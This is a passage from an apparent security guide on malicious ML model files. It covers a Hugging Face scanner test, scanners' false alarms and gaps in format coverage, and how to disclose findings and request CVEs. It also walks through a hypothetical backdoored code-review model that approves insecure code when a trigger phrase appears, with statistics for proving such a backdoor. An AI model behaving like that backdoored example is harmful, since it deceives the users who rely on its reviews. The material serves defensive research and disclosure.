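Digregorio and colleagues ran their scanner test several weeks after the Keras and Skops CVEs became public, which gave the scanner companies a chance to respond. They uploaded an undisguised exploit for each of the six flaws they had found, along with five Keras models for comparison. One of these models had a malicious Lambda layer (a layer containing the developer's own Python code), two had a Lambda layer that did nothing, and two had no Lambda layer.

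Four scanners checked each file: picklescan, ClamAV (a general antivirus program), and model scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. Hugging Face then displayed the most severe of the four results as the final label.

| Files | Malicious? | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit for the first Keras flaw | Yes | Unsafe |
| Exploit that turns off Keras's safe mode | Yes | None, because one scan never finished |
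| Keras exploit in the older HDF5 format | Yes | Unsafe |
| Two exploits in the .skops format | Yes | Safe |
| Skops exploit that uses pickle | Yes | Unsafe |
| Keras model with a malicious Lambda layer | Yes | Unsafe |
| Two Keras models with harmless Lambda layers | No | Unsafe |
| Two Keras models without Lambda layers | No | Safe |

Four of the seven malicious files received the right label. So did two of the four harmless ones.

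JFrog's scanner labelled both malicious Lambda models "Unsafe" (the HDF5 exploit is also a Lambda model), but it gave both harmless Lambda models the same label and reported that they contained malicious code. In this test, it was apparently detecting the presence of a Lambda layer, not what the layer did. Protect AI's scanner labelled the two harmless Lambda models "Suspicious", found no issue in the malicious .keras one and returned no result for the malicious HDF5 one. A report that listed only the missed exploits would have left out both scanners' false alarms on the harmless models.

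Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the author intended, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. This policy is sensible if the label means only that a model can run code, but it misleads users who think that somebody has found an attack. By April 2025, Protect AI had recorded 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Because the policy also flags harmless code, readers can't tell from these totals how many of the models were malicious.

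False alarms matter a lot because most shared models are harmless. Suppose a hub scans 100,000 files, of which 100 are malicious, with a scanner that has ModelScan's error rates. It would catch about 89 of the malicious files but also flag about 6,340 harmless ones, so only one warning in 72 would be correct. Users who see that many false warnings will start to ignore warnings altogether. A scanner that flagged every file would miss nothing, so the number of misses alone is a poor measure of a scanner's quality.

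No scanner covered the .skops format. For the two .skops exploits, Protect AI's scanner returned "No issue", JFrog's returned "not a model" and Hugging Face displayed "Safe". Hugging Face could have shown "not supported" instead. That change would protect users from every unsupported format at once, whereas a detection rule for one Skops exploit would cover only similar files. In the Milan team's survey, 39 of 53 respondents said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub with integrated scanners, so showing "Safe" for a file that no scanner covers can do real harm.

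Eleven files are too few to estimate error rates, and the scanners may have changed since the test. They are enough to demonstrate specific faults, which is all that a report to a scanner company needs to do. Such a report should include:

- the scanner's name, its version if known, the date and the exact label
- the hash of every file, with the malicious files available privately
- harmless files that resemble the malicious ones as closely as possible
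- the number of misses and the number of false alarms
- whether the company says it supports the format, and what it says the label means

The finder should send the report to the hub as well as the scanner company, because the hub chooses how to combine the results. For a loader bug, the finder can often publish the root cause on the day of the fix. When a scanner has missed a function, however, the function's name is most of what an attacker needs, and other scanners may have the same gap in their blocklists. It is better to wait to publish the name until the makers of those scanners have had time to check their lists. In *ShadowPickle*, a July 2026 paper on attacks that scanners miss, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun withheld their finished malicious models from the public but released the scripts that make them. This protects people from loading a malicious file by accident but does little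 to stop an attacker.

### Proving that a model has a backdoor

huntr counts backdoors as model-format vulnerabilities, alongside deserialization flaws. It describes them as malicious functions that somebody has intentionally hidden in a model, but it sets no standard for proving that one exists.

How a finder proves that a model has a backdoor depends on where the backdoor is. An architectural backdoor consists of operations added to the model's structure that detect a trigger and change the output. The finder can point to these operations, and another person can read them. Protect AI scans for such backdoors in ONNX and SavedModel files. A backdoor in the weights consists of numbers that may also do the model's ordinary work, so the finder usually cannot point to a single line. Instead, the finder has to show statistically that the trigger changes the model's behaviour.

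Suppose a shared model reviews code, and a finder suspects that it approves insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the comments. The finder submits 300 insecure programs to the model twice, once with the phrase and once without it. The model approves 285 of them with the phrase and none without it.

The trigger therefore worked in 95% of trials, and a standard 95% confidence interval puts the true rate between about 92% and 97%. The result for clean inputs needs more care, because seeing no approvals in 300 trials doesn't prove that the model never approves insecure code by itself. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none is:

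(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The chance of seeing no occurrences in 300 trials falls to 5% when the rate p is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.00994, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is just under 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials approximates this bound, so the finder would need about 3,000 clean inputs to bring it down to 0.1%.

The difference between 95% and less than 1% is far too large to be luck. But the calculation is valid only if the programs are a fair sample of the code people would submit. Three hundred slight variations on one program would give much weaker evidence than 300 different programs.

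The finder also has to rule out other explanations. If any strange phrase disrupts the model's output, the model is unreliable but may not have a backdoor. The finder can check this by testing other phrases of similar length. If the uploader adapted the model from a well-known one, the finder should run the same test on the original. If the trigger works equally well there, this uploader did not introduce it.

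Searching for a trigger can produce false discoveries too. Imagine a different model that misbehaves at random in 5% of its answers. A finder who tries 1,000 phrases ten times each should expect about one of them to produce the bad behaviour at least four times by chance. The finder should therefore choose a phrase before testing it on new inputs, and report how many phrases they tried.

For the code-review model, the evidence could fit in a short table.

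| Part of the report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Model | Hash of each weight file, the hub page and the exact commit |
| Setup | Loader version, full instructions given to the model and randomness settings |
| What counts as the behaviour | The model answers "approve" to a program with a known security flaw |
| With the trigger | 285 of 300 |
| Without the trigger | 0 of 300 |
| With other unusual phrases | 2 of 300 |
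| Original model, with the trigger | 0 of 300 |
| Search | 40 phrases tried, then a final test on new programs |

Even these results don't prove that anyone planted the backdoor, because a model can learn an odd association from its training data by accident. The uploader's training data or a record of changes to the weights might show which happened, but a finder will rarely have either. The report should therefore state the measured effect and present intent as a hypothesis. A company that uses the model to approve code has to stop whether the backdoor was planted or accidental.

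### Who can act once people have copied the model

The uploader can publish clean weights, but the uploader may be the attacker. The hub can remove the page and use the file's hash to look for exact copies. Neither can delete copies on other people's computers. Someone may also have converted the model to another format or trained it further, which changes the hash and may leave the backdoor in place.

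In practice, everyone who runs a copy has to replace it. The usual private waiting period is therefore less useful, because no maintainer is preparing a fix that will reach them all. The finder should tell the hub first, and also the uploader unless there are signs that the uploader is responsible. Any companies the finder knows to be building on the model also need early notice. A week or two should be enough for the hub to investigate and take the page down. After that, the main effect of keeping the model's name secret is that people go on using it.

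Whether to publish the trigger is a harder decision. People with a converted or retrained copy need the trigger to test their copy, and a company that can't replace the model at once could block inputs containing the trigger. But publication would also let anyone use the backdoor against people who haven't heard the news, whereas before only the person who planted it and anyone they told could do so.

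The finder should normally publish the model's identity, its hashes and a description of the behaviour, and share the trigger privately with the hub and with operators who can show they run a copy. If ordinary users type the trigger by accident, the finder should publish it immediately, because it is already causing harm and users can avoid it once they know it. A finder who shares the model itself as evidence should restrict access to it, as with any other dangerous file.

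### Whether a CVE can name a model

Under the CVE Program's rules, CVE Numbering Authorities may not refuse an identifier solely because the technology is AI, and they should assign one whether or not a fix exists. A CVE record has to identify at least one affected product by details such as its supplier, name, version or date. For a model, the hub account, model name and commit could meet that requirement.

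Under the rules, a product modified to become malicious, for example with a backdoor, *may* also count as a vulnerability. This fits a case where an attacker tampers with a respected company's model. It fits less well when an attacker trains and uploads a malicious model from the start, because nobody has modified a legitimate product. CNAs must not assign CVEs to general-purpose malicious code, and they might classify such a model that way, though the hub would still have good reason to remove it.

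NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should rarely receive CVEs. NVIDIA asks whether the model has failed in its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and whether an identifier would help users find and repair that model. Most attacks fail these tests. For example, anyone with unrestricted access to a model can try to extract its training data or find inputs that it misclassifies, so a CVE would only restate a problem common to all models. When loading a model executes code, NVIDIA attributes the flaw to the framework or file format.

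NVIDIA makes one exception, for models deliberately poisoned during training. The poisoned weights are a specific file that people can track, so they "may warrant CVE-level tracking", although NVIDIA thinks checks on where models and data come from will often work better. The distinction is sound, although NVIDIA makes AI software and has an interest in how the rules treat its products. The code-review model passes both tests, because its behaviour defeats a security check and users can remove the danger by replacing its weights.

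The CVE Program's discussions have focused on the software around models. According to minutes from the CVE Board (2025), its AI working group presented a draft playbook on 1 October 2025 that covered model deserialization bugs and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads). The group said that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. In July 2026, the programme held a public forum on using AI to discover vulnerabilities (CVE Program, 2026). Each CVE Numbering Authority also sets its own scope. OpenAI (2025), for example, covers technical security flaws that could compromise its systems, its data or the software it distributes.

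A CVE for a backdoored model would give everyone the same name for the problem, but it would help less with finding copies of the model. At the July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers already make it hard to match flaws in one component to the products that contain it. Models would make this worse, because people rename, convert and retrain them. Under the CVE rules, products that share the same vulnerable code share one CVE, so one identifier could reasonably cover all the copies. Someone would still have to test whether a retrained copy had kept the backdoor, perhaps by repeating the 600 trials.

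A finder should request a CVE when a backdoor is in a specific, widely used set of weights and strong measurements support the finding. The request should not delay the report to the hub, which can protect new users within hours.

### Proposals for separate AI flaw reports

Some researchers think AI needs its own reporting system. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that CVE and related systems suit static flaws in code but do not account for vulnerabilities that emerge from a model's behaviour. It calls for a global database of AI vulnerabilities. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* instead recommends adding new AI standards to established systems such as CVE. In *No CVE, no problem*, a post for the security company Zafran, Keller blames inconsistent reporting and uneven repairs on the lack of an internationally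 adopted standard.

Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2025 that researchers use standardised reports for AI flaws, and that the field build better ways to send those reports to everyone affected. The second proposal matters more for backdoors, because a finder can already write a good report with hashes, counts and controls, but has no reliable way to reach people who downloaded the model months ago or who use a retrained copy under another name.

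A separate database could hold trial counts and a list of derived models, which a CVE record was not designed to hold. But security teams already watch for CVEs, and many would not check another list. The separate database could hold a flaw report with the measurements, and the CVE, if a CNA agrees to assign one, could link to that report. Model hubs could do more than either database by recording each model's parent and notifying the owners of derived models when someone confirms a backdoor in the original.
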